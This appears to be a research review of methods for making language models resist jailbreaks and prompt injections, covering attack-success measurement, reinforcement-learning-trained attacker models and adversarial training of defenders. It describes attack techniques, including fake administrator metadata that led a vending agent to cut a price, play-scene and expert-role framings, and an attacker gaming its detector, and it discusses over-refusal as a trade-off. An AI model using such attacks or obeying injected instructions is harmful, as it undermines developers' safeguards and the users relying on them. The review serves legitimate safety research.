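# Training Attackers, Defenders or Both to Make Language Models Resist Jailbreaks

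## Jailbreaks, attackers, defenders and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers have tried several ways to make models harder to jailbreak. Some train a second model to find attacks, then use what it finds. Some train the target model, or a separate classifier that screens its inputs and outputs, on the strongest attacks they can devise. Others train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that each adapts to the other. Researchers disagree about which approach produces lasting resistance. They disagree partly about training and partly about how to count successful attacks, since a model that resists 99% of attacks can look very safe or quite unsafe depending on how many tries the attacker gets.

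### Refusal training and the ways around it

Language models first learn to continue text from a large part of the internet, including harmful text. Developers then add safety training, usually in two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same procedure will train a model to attack if it rewards successful attacks.

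*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training leaves gaps because models learn their abilities from very diverse text, while safety training depends on curated examples that cannot cover every hostile input. It cites work in which GPT-4 and related models answered harmful requests after a rewording as slight as a change of tense. Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a model to refuse to write insults about a named colleague. A user who asks for a scene in a play and gets the insult as a line of dialogue has jailbroken the model.

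A prompt injection is a different attack, which makes a model follow instructions from someone who lacks the authority to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case at OpenAI, where an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) runs an office vending machine. The paper's attacking model sent the agent a message with invented metadata that marked the sender as a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An injection is direct if the user types it to override the developer's instructions, and indirect if it is in a web page, file or email that the agent reads while doing something else. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over anything a tool returns.

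Results on jailbreaks may not carry over to injections, because the two attacks break different rules. The model should not write the insult for anyone, whereas changing a price is part of the vending agent's job, and the request was wrong only because of who made it. A model could therefore be excellent at recognising harmful content and still obey a stranger's email. The model should also respond differently to the two attacks. It should refuse a jailbreak or give a safe answer, but when it meets an indirect injection it should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, so stopping would also be a failure. Wallace and colleagues accordingly reward their models differently in the two cases, and they note that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks.

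Even within prompt injection, attack success rates vary widely with the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections and 3.77% of indirect ones in the company's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. VentureBeat reported a wider gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

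A model that refuses every request resists jailbreaks but is useless, so any claim of improved resistance needs an accompanying measurement of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) included 40 harmless queries, such as a request for a story, written in the same grammatical style as a standard set of harmful ones. A model trained with R2D2, an earlier robustness method, often refused them. Earlier tests had missed this because they measured safety with the model's normal chat formatting on and usefulness with it off. The trade-off persists. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refuses more.

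### Who attacks, who defends and who decides

The attacker is the model or algorithm that writes the inputs, and the defender is the model that receives them. A judge decides whether an attack worked. For some rules, the judge can be a few lines of code that check, for example, whether the output contains a word the developer's instructions forbid. It is harder to decide whether an answer gives real help with something dangerous, and the judge is then usually another language model with a scoring guide. That model also makes mistakes.

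Attackers differ in how much access they have to the defender. A white-box attacker has the defender's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the chance of a bad answer. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box method, searches for a string of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to append to a request. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. GPT-Red is an intermediate case. It queries its defender as a black box, but it often also receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to its tokens, which is more than a chat user sees.

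Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar patterns but fail against new ones. For its coding tests, the company used Shade, an adaptive tool from the security firm Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight.

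### One attempt or a hundred

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies calculate attack success rate (ASR) as the share of *goals* the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. Two versions need separate names: ASR per attempt, which is the chance that a single try succeeds, and ASR within *k* attempts, which is the share of goals for which at least one of *k* tries succeeds.

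The arithmetic connecting them is short if attempts are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 attempts the figure is 98%.

Generation Exploitation, which varies the defender's sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged, had a reported ASR of 0.89 on a Llama 2 model, against 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had drawn 392 responses per request (8 from each of 49 settings) and succeeded if the judge counted the best of them as a jailbreak, while GCG got only one response. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better. The same team then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat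 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random, and reached an ASR of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model, with a slightly different judge. Some of the requests asked for nothing that any provider forbids, which inflates both figures, but the comparison still suggests that much of the success credited to clever attacks comes from repeated attempts.

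But real attempts are not independent draws with one shared probability, so the formula can greatly overestimate the success rate. Goals differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 10 of them and no chance on the other 90. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, as before. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has reached about 10% of the goals, not the 63% given by the formula. Attempts at the same goal also resemble one another, so if a defender has learned to ignore a trick, ten variants of it are likely to fail together.

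An attacker that learns from the defender's replies can improve its next try, which raises its success rate. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent tries with one that refined its attack over the same number of queries. The refining attacker succeeded more often, by a margin that grew with the number of queries.

The table compares reported rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The Gray Swan benchmark figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

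| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported ASR | Formula predicts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% | Anthropic |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 17.7% | 200 | 70.0% | nearly 100% | Anthropic |
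| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% | Schneier on Security |

The formula's predictions are fairly accurate for ten or fifteen attempts but far too high for a hundred or more. The coding rows are stronger evidence than the others because the attacker had 200 attempts to refine its attack and still fell far short of the prediction.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how unequal difficulty among requests affects the average success rate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had tested an attack that makes a small random change to the request on every try. Averaged over requests, −log(ASR) fell roughly as a power law, *ak*^(−*b*), in the number of attempts *k*. For any single request, however, the formula above makes the same quantity fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues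 confirmed the exponential fall on individual requests and traced the slower average to a tail of requests with tiny success probabilities. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of requests with success probability *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law, which is consistent with the theory because every request to it eventually got through, so there was no such tail.

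How closely ASR follows the power law is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the fit is not exact, and attributes a reported speed-up at large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the test sets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a two-humped distribution, in which some harmful behaviours can be elicited on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others rarely can. In one of its tests, on an undefended Llama model, ASR rose from 49.9% on one attempt to 95.0% within 100 attempts. If every behaviour had the same 49.9% chance of being elicited on each independent attempt, ASR would have reached essentially 100%. A many-attempt rate therefore has to be measured, because it cannot be calculated from a single-attempt rate alone.

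### The objective behind adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Its standard mathematical form comes from image classification, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

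$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

Reading from the inside out:

- *x* is an input and *y* the correct output. For an image classifier these are a picture and its label; for a language model, a harmful request and a safe answer.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make.
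- *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from *y*.
- The maximum over *δ* picks the allowed change that does the most damage.
- 𝔼 averages that worst-case damage over the pairs of *x* and *y* that the data supply.
- *θ* stands for the defender's parameters, and the minimum over *θ* says to choose the parameters that keep the average as low as possible. They can equally be the parameters of a separate guard.

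The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formula is appealing because a worst-case loss close to zero guarantees that no attack in 𝒮 works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside 𝒮.

The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody knows how to do exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point near the image, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside 𝒮 if it has left. They ran this from 100,000 starting points on individual images and got very similar losses each time, which they took as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better.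 Each training step replaced the images with their attacked versions and updated the network as usual. On small colour photographs, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and over 64% against black-box ones. On handwritten digits, the figures were above 89% and 95%.

The inner problem is harder for language than for images. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts. If the attacker may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes, and GCG can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find a good one. It is also unclear what 𝒮 should contain. A tiny change to an image has a natural definition, but a jailbreak may rewrite the request completely. A defender trained against every possible suffix would have no guarantee of resisting a request rewritten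 as a scene from a play.

The designs differ mainly in what they substitute for the inner maximum. One approach keeps the gradient search, which developers can always run because they have the model's parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the discrete search by perturbing the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, and their training used 299 times less computation than R2D2, which searches over actual tokens. However, the perturbed vectors no longer correspond to any text a person could type, so resistance to real jailbreaks has to be shown separately.

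Another approach replaces the search with an attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write inputs that succeed. It can rewrite an entire request and needs only black-box access. But the maximum is now limited to the strongest attacks this model can write. If the attacker settles into one or two kinds of attack, a failure called mode collapse, the defender learns to resist only those. If the attacker stays fixed while the defender improves, the attacks become less effective.

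Developers can instead keep training the attacker alongside the defender, which turns the objective into a game between two learners. In a controlled experiment on instruction-ranking tasks, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender against each of three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender and refine its attempts, and one that learned throughout. On held-out direct injections, the defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

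## The case for training an attacker

Developers can train a model to refuse an attack only after someone has found it. The training then takes little work, because the model can write its own refusals when told to refuse, and developers can fine-tune a small model on them in an hour or two. Researchers who favour training an attacker therefore see finding new failures as the main difficulty. Human testers find them slowly, and a fixed benchmark stops being informative once developers have trained their models on similar examples.

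In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set out to train an attacker that would find many different successful attacks, which a developer could use to evaluate and train a defender. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, add that the failures worth finding keep changing. For example, models now write and run code, so developers at NVIDIA and elsewhere need to know whether a model will produce malware or import software packages that don't exist. The usual content-safety classifiers were trained on few examples of either. An attacker that accepts any goal in plain language could test for a new failure as soon as somebody thinks of it.

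The argument also depends on reusing the attacker. If one attacker works against many defenders, its cost is spread over all of them, and each successful attack becomes a training example. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) puts the cost of a training run at about $50 for an attacker with one goal and $200 for one with several.

### How an attacker learns

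Perez, Huang and colleagues set out the basic loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model, the attacker, wrote prompts, another answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for harm. In some versions they only prompted the attacker, and in others they trained it by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. According to Beutel and colleagues, prompted attackers in this kind of work wrote varied attacks that seldom succeeded, while trained attackers succeeded but repeated nearly the same attack.

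Later studies keep the loop and change its parts. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The program gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to insult a named colleague.
2. The attacker writes a group of attacks aimed at that goal.
3. The defender answers each of them. Its parameters do not change.
4. The judge scores each answer, for instance 1 for an insult and 0 for a refusal.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters so that attacks with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

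The last step describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in three of the studies below. If two of six attacks succeed, the average score is one third, so training makes the two successful attacks more likely and the four failed ones less likely.

In symbols, the attacker's training aims at

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta,\;y\sim D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

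Here *θ* stands for the attacker's parameters, *x* is an attack, *y* is the answer of the defender *D*, and *r* is the judge's score. The second term penalizes drift from *p*_ref, the attacker as it was before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained attacker's probabilities over possible attacks have moved from those of *p*_ref, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the attacks readable, since an attacker trained only to maximize reward might end up writing nonsense strings that happen to work.

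### Why the attacks narrow

Nothing in this objective rewards variety. Its exact solution is known:

$$p^{*}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where *r̄*(*x*) is the average score that attack *x* earns. Take *β* = 0.04, and two attacks that the starting model is equally likely to write. If one earns 0.9 on average and the other 1.0, the perfectly trained attacker writes the second about 12 times as often.

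Even when attacks are equally good, an attacker that ignores most of them loses very little value. An attacker *p* falls short of the best possible value by exactly *β* times the KL divergence of *p* from *p*\*. Suppose *p*\* divides its probability equally among ten kinds of attack, and a trained attacker uses only one kind, choosing among attacks of that kind in the same proportions as *p*\* does. Its shortfall is *β* ln 10, or about 0.09, when a single success is worth 1. The attacker is unlikely to recover from this narrowing, called mode collapse, because it gets scores only for attacks it writes. Once it has learned that a scene from a play will produce the insult, it writes more plays and has fewer chances to discover anything else.

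Burzyński and colleagues tested how much the penalty helps. When they removed it, two of three training runs ended with almost no randomness left in the attacker's output, although the judge's scores were about as high as with a moderate penalty. Anyone who looks only at the success rate can therefore miss the collapse. When they made the penalty four times its usual size, two of three runs failed before reaching the unmodified defender.

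### Keeping the attacks varied

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added a term to the reward that encourages attacks unlike earlier ones. In *Active Attacks* (2025), Yun, St-Charles and colleagues object that this method relies on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns only from newly generated attacks. An attacker trained with PPO cannot learn again from its earlier successes and may forget them.

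Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the objective in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-teaming and Safety Tuning*. They used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to produce each item with probability proportional to its reward. Writing *R*(*x*) for the right-hand side of the formula for *p*\*, the loss on an attack is

$$\big(\log p_\theta(x)+\log Z-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

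where *Z* is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is zero only if the attacker writes *x* exactly as often as *p*\* would. The best possible attacker is therefore the same as before, but training penalises it for writing a good attack too rarely as well as for writing a bad one too often. The loss also applies to any stored attack, so the attacker can keep learning from old ones.

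In tests by Yun and colleagues, a GFlowNet attacker still produced prompts similar to the first ones that worked. They print three of its prompts, all asking in slightly different words how to find out where a person lives. The usual measure of variety averages the distances between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a set of prompts can score well even when nearly all of them concern one kind of harm. Yun and colleagues therefore added a second measure, based on the hazard category that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 assigns to each prompt.

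Beutel and colleagues assign the attacker its goals instead of letting it choose them. A language model generates a long list of goals, or converts an existing collection of human attacks into goals, and writes a yes-or-no question for each one. If the goal of a prompt injection is to make the defender urge the user to exercise, a judge model assesses whether the defender's text urges daily exercise, and its probability of answering yes becomes the reward. An attacker that repeats one successful trick on every goal gets no reward on the goals where the trick fails. The method also works for indirect prompt injection, where no single classifier could recognise every outcome an intruder might want.

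The researchers found that separate goals were not enough, because the attacker still learned a few tactics and used them for every goal. They then had it write several attacks in a row while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded each new attack for succeeding and for differing in style from those before it. They report considerably more variety than earlier methods achieved, with high success rates. They designed the measure of style themselves and also used it in the reward, so some improvement on it was to be expected.

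#### Removing the easy attacks

*Active Attacks* changes the defender. The attacker trains against it for a while, and the program saves every prompt that scores above a threshold. The defender then writes refusals to the saved prompts, and fine-tuning it on those refusals makes the old attacks ineffective. A fresh copy of the starting attacker then trains against the hardened defender and has to find different attacks. The variety of attacks stopped rising after about five rounds. The hardening added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of 22 and a half hours.

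Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the attacker and four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters as defenders. They compared their method, Active Attacks, with a prompted attacker, an attacker fine-tuned on known attacks, plain reinforcement learning, the novelty reward and the GFlowNet. For each method, they fine-tuned a copy of each defender on 1,024 prompts from that method, then attacked every copy with prompts from all the methods. Defenders trained on the Active Attacks prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for the GFlowNet, 82.9% for the novelty reward and 39.6% with no extra training.

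Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, although the two figures measure different attacks against different defenders. The 31.28% figure is good evidence that the GFlowNet had missed whole kinds of attack. The 440-fold ratio between the figures is much less informative, since 0.07% of 1,024 prompts is less than one prompt.

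The near-perfect resistance was measured on fixed sets of prompts, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defenders. The defenders may also have learned to refuse harmless requests. One of the printed Active Attacks prompts asks for a yes or no on whether it is wrong to want to hurt people, which a model can answer harmlessly. Yun and colleagues found little change on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not detect over-refusal.

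### Learning when every attempt fails

An attacker facing a well-trained defender has a more basic difficulty. If all six attacks in a group meet a refusal, all six score zero, none is above average, and the attacker learns nothing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, deal with this in three stages:

- **Cold start.** The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, learns to imitate 2,000 known jailbreaks, each with a written plan.
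- **Warm-up.** It practises on 1,000 goals without any defender. It earns reward for attacks that still pursue the goal, and more for those that differ most from the rest of their group.
- **Training against weakened defenders.** The researchers fine-tune the defender on 100 harmful answers for one, two or three passes, which gives three copies with progressively less resistance. The attacker starts with the weakest copy and works up, over 5,000 goals. Only successful attacks earn reward, with a bonus for being different.

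On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Jailbreak-R1 had an average ASR of 65% over eight models, against 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of tactics by trial and error. Jailbreak-R1's rates ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna 7B, and all eight models are now old. Without the cold start, its average fell to 56% and the attacks became less varied. When Guo and colleagues skipped the weakened copies and trained directly on the original defender, the reward never rose steadily. Over the whole sequence, success rose but variety fell, so the diversity bonuses slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

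Burzyński and colleagues made the progression more gradual. They trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the defender's weights, that almost eliminates refusals. Adding only a fraction *α* of the adapter removes some of the refusals. Training begins with the whole adapter (*α* = 1). Whenever the judge's average score for a group of attacks reaches 60 out of 100, *α* falls by 0.2, until the attacker faces the unmodified defender at *α* = 0. The step size matters, because with steps of 0.5 all three test runs reached the unmodified defender and then failed against it.

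The attacker was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and the defenders were Gemma 4 31B, with and without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b. The attacker's goals were to elicit detailed instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. One rival method trained the attacker directly on the original defender. The other was the propensity bound (PRBO), from *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025). PRBO samples answers from a weakened copy of the defender, scores them, and corrects for how likely the original defender was to give them.

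When each attacker had a single goal, the curriculum had the highest success rate per attempt in all twelve combinations of goal and defender. Its average success rates ranged from under 1% to 50% on Gemma and from 26% to 61% on gpt-oss, while each rival method had appreciable success in only one combination. But the researchers had chosen goals on which a lightly fine-tuned attacker failed thousands of times in a row, and direct training started from that kind of attacker. Direct training's zero success rates therefore confirm that the goals were hard, but they are little evidence of how often a developer would need a curriculum.

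The ranking changed when one attacker trained on eight goals together. On 39 goals held out of training, the success rates on Gemma were 60% for PRBO, 44% for the curriculum and 7% for direct training. On gpt-oss they were 63%, 54% and 56%, so the curriculum came last. A likely reason is that a mixed set of goals already contains easy ones, and what the attacker learns on those helps with the rest. A developer with many goals may therefore not need a special curriculum, at least against some defenders. All these rates depend on a language-model judge, and when the researchers tried other judges, the verdicts of different models matched in only 78% to 90% of cases.

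Solving the sparse-reward problem didn't solve mode collapse. Attackers trained separately, on different substances, arrived at similar tactics. They usually gave the defender an expert role and framed the request as teaching. Both remedies also require the defender's weights to fine-tune the weakened copies. Outside testers of a closed model don't have those weights, though its developer does.

### New goals and known tactics

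To find unknown failures, attackers have to work on goals they never trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the attacker and goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The fifteen training goals mostly concerned insults, slurs and sexual content, while the unseen goals concerned code, including malware and imports of non-existent packages. During training, a language model judged success using five generated questions per goal. On the unseen goals, garak's own detectors judged success, most of which are simple pattern-matching programs.

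The best attacker reached 85% on the training goals, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On unseen goals it reached 29%, up from 21%, which is a real but small gain. The change of judge may explain part of the difference between the two gains, and every attacker scored zero on some unseen goals because the generated instructions had drifted away from what the detector was designed to detect. However, longer training kept improving results on familiar goals after results on some unseen goals had started to fall, which suggests that the attacker was partly memorising its goals.

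Training with many goals reduced one kind of cheating. In earlier trials with malware as the only goal, the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, because the detector counted any code as a success. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this with many goals and a separate set of questions for each. However, the trained attackers' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's. A diversity reward improved both variety and success on unseen goals in one configuration, but training collapsed completely when the reward was added to the configuration that had worked best without it.

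Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, leave the attacker untrained and instead train a small program to choose its instructions. They build on *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics and had an attacker combine them at random. One request and two tactics can be combined in over 8 trillion ways. Zymet and colleagues choose among these combinations with a contextual bandit, a program that picks one option at a time and learns from the result. On each trial, the bandit draws 500 random combinations, and a network of about 2,200 parameters predicts how well each will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The bandit then draws a random score for each combination, based on the prediction and its uncertainty, and passes the highest scorer to the attacker, Mixtral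 8x7B. Uncertain combinations sometimes draw high scores, so the bandit keeps exploring, to a degree controlled by one setting.

Across 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B, random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time, a cautious bandit 15.5% and an aggressive one 45.0%. On Mistral 7B, the aggressive bandit succeeded more than twice as often as random combination (5,673 times against 2,521) but covered only 9% more distinct harmful requests. The cautious bandit succeeded 3,626 times and covered 25% more requests than random combination. It is the better choice for a team that wants training data for many kinds of failure, despite its lower success rate.

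The bandit's HarmBench scores of 100% on Mistral 7B and 93% on Llama 3 70B look better than they are. They allow 150 attempts per request, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt rates above. The bandit had also already trained for 10,000 attempts on the same defender, and the rivals' scores came from an earlier paper. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the successful attacks fell into categories the original dataset had already documented. The method therefore gives little support to the argument from unknown failures, and is better evidence for the more modest use of efficiently checking a particular defender against known kinds of attack.

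The table lists the five studies. Rates in different rows are not comparable because the judges, goals and numbers of attempts differ.

| Study | Attacker | Defenders | ASR, with comparison | Variety, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, trained | Eight models, four of them closed | 65%; AutoDAN-Turbo 52% | 0.96–0.99; AutoDAN-Turbo 0.90–0.93 (higher is more varied) |
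| Yun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | Four open models; figures are for Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87%; GFlowNet 82% | 0.53; GFlowNet 0.47 (higher is more varied) |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, trained | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Unseen goals 29%; untrained attacker 21% | Slightly below the untrained attacker |
| Zymet and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, untrained, with aggressive bandit | Three open models; figures are for Llama 3 70B | 45%; random combination 9% | Similarity 0.35; random combination 0.26 (lower is more varied) |
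| Burzyński and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, trained | Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b; figures are for Gemma | Unseen goals 44%; PRBO 60%, direct training 7% | Similar tactics across runs |

### One defender's quirks

In most of these studies, the attacker trained against defenders that did not learn from its attacks. One possible objection is that such an attacker learns the quirks of one model, which would undermine the claim that it can test many models.

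Zymet and colleagues ran the most direct check by training a bandit on one defender, stopping its learning and using it on another. The aggressive bandit trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded on 55.5% of attempts against Mistral 7B, almost as often as one trained on Mistral itself (56.7%). The bandit trained on Mistral succeeded on 25.4% of attempts against Llama, compared with 45.0% for one trained on Llama. Both transferred bandits did better than random combination. Zymet and colleagues suggest training on easy defenders and moving to harder ones, because the gain relative to random combination was larger in that direction. The figures seem to support the opposite order, since the bandit trained on the harder model did almost as well on the new defender as one trained there. This is a mild test of the objection, because a bandit learns which topics and tactics tend to work, and that probably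 carries over better than the exact wording that reinforcement learning can fit to one model.

Jailbreak-R1 gives some evidence about wording. An outsider cannot make the weakened copies of a closed model that its training requires, so its 62% success on GPT-4o and 36% on Claude 3.5 presumably come from transfer. Guo and colleagues also gave the finished attacker extra training against Llama 2 7B alone. Success rose by 3.8% on that model and improved on Qwen2.5 7B and Vicuna 7B, but fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. So the extra training taught the attacker something specific to certain models. In the NVIDIA study, an attacker trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, compared with 29% for the best overall attacker, which was trained against Gemma 3 12B. Other settings may have differed too, but the gap is about as large as the whole gain from training.

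The objection applies more strongly to the training data an attacker produces. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, of up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that each method had found by attacking Qwen2.5 1.5B. The GFlowNet's prompts had raised the small model's resistance to 89%, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached only 62% with them, compared with 76% with prompts from an untrained attacker. With prompts from Active Attacks, all nine models reached at least 97%. So a narrow attacker does produce data suited to the model it trained on, and variety largely fixes this. The caveat about fixed prompts applies here too, and some of the test prompts came from Active Attacks itself.

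All these transfer tests move an attacker to a different model that has not yet learned from its attacks. A developer who uses the attacker for defence instead keeps the same model and trains it on what the attacker found. A frozen attacker then quickly loses its value. The GFlowNet prompts, for example, had a success rate of only 0.07% against a hardened defender. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that a defender became more robust when its attacker kept learning than when the attacker was fixed. *Active Attacks* partly addresses this problem by starting a new attacker after each hardening, but it stops after a few rounds and does not test the last defender with an attacker trained against it.

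## The case for training the defender on worst-case inputs

A developer who wants only a robust defender doesn't need an attacking model. Because the developer has the defender's parameters, an algorithm can use gradients to find a very damaging change to the input, train the defender to refuse despite it, and then discard the change. These attacks must be hard for the defender to resist, and each must take little compute because training uses thousands of them. They don't need to be fluent, since nobody has to read them, and they don't need to work on other models or even be text.

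This design also avoids the weakness of a frozen attacker, whose attacks soon stop working on the model that learns from them. The algorithm computes new attacks against the current defender throughout training. This should also reduce the need to diversify the attacks deliberately, since once the defender resists one attack, the next search has to find a different one.

The methods all approximate the min-max objective but differ in where they apply the attacker's change. Given a request for an insult about a named colleague, an algorithm can append tokens to the request, shift the embeddings of its tokens, or shift the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from the embeddings at each layer.

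### Searching over tokens

Early attempts at adversarial training for language models used a fixed set of attacks or regenerated them only a few times, because strong attacks took so much computation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They found that no attack or defence worked uniformly well and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which runs a strong token-search attack during training.

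R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, and GCG goes on improving the suffixes as the defender changes. Each training step uses 32 of these requests and 224 ordinary conversations. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the loss to minimise is

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(v\mid u).$$

Here *f* is the probability that the defender gives to a reply, *x* is a harmful request and *δ* is the attack on it.

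- **Toward term.** −log *f*(*y* | *x* + *δ*) falls as the refusal *y* becomes more likely under attack.
- **Away term.** log *f*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*) falls as the harmful reply *ŷ*, which the attack tries to elicit, becomes less likely.
- **Utility term.** −log *f*(*v* | *u*) falls as the defender gives a good answer *v* to an ordinary request *u*. Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed this term to stop the model from refusing everything.

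The attack differs slightly from the one used on image classifiers, which looks for whatever makes the correct output least likely. This attack tries to make one chosen harmful reply more likely, and later researchers came to see that choice as a limitation.

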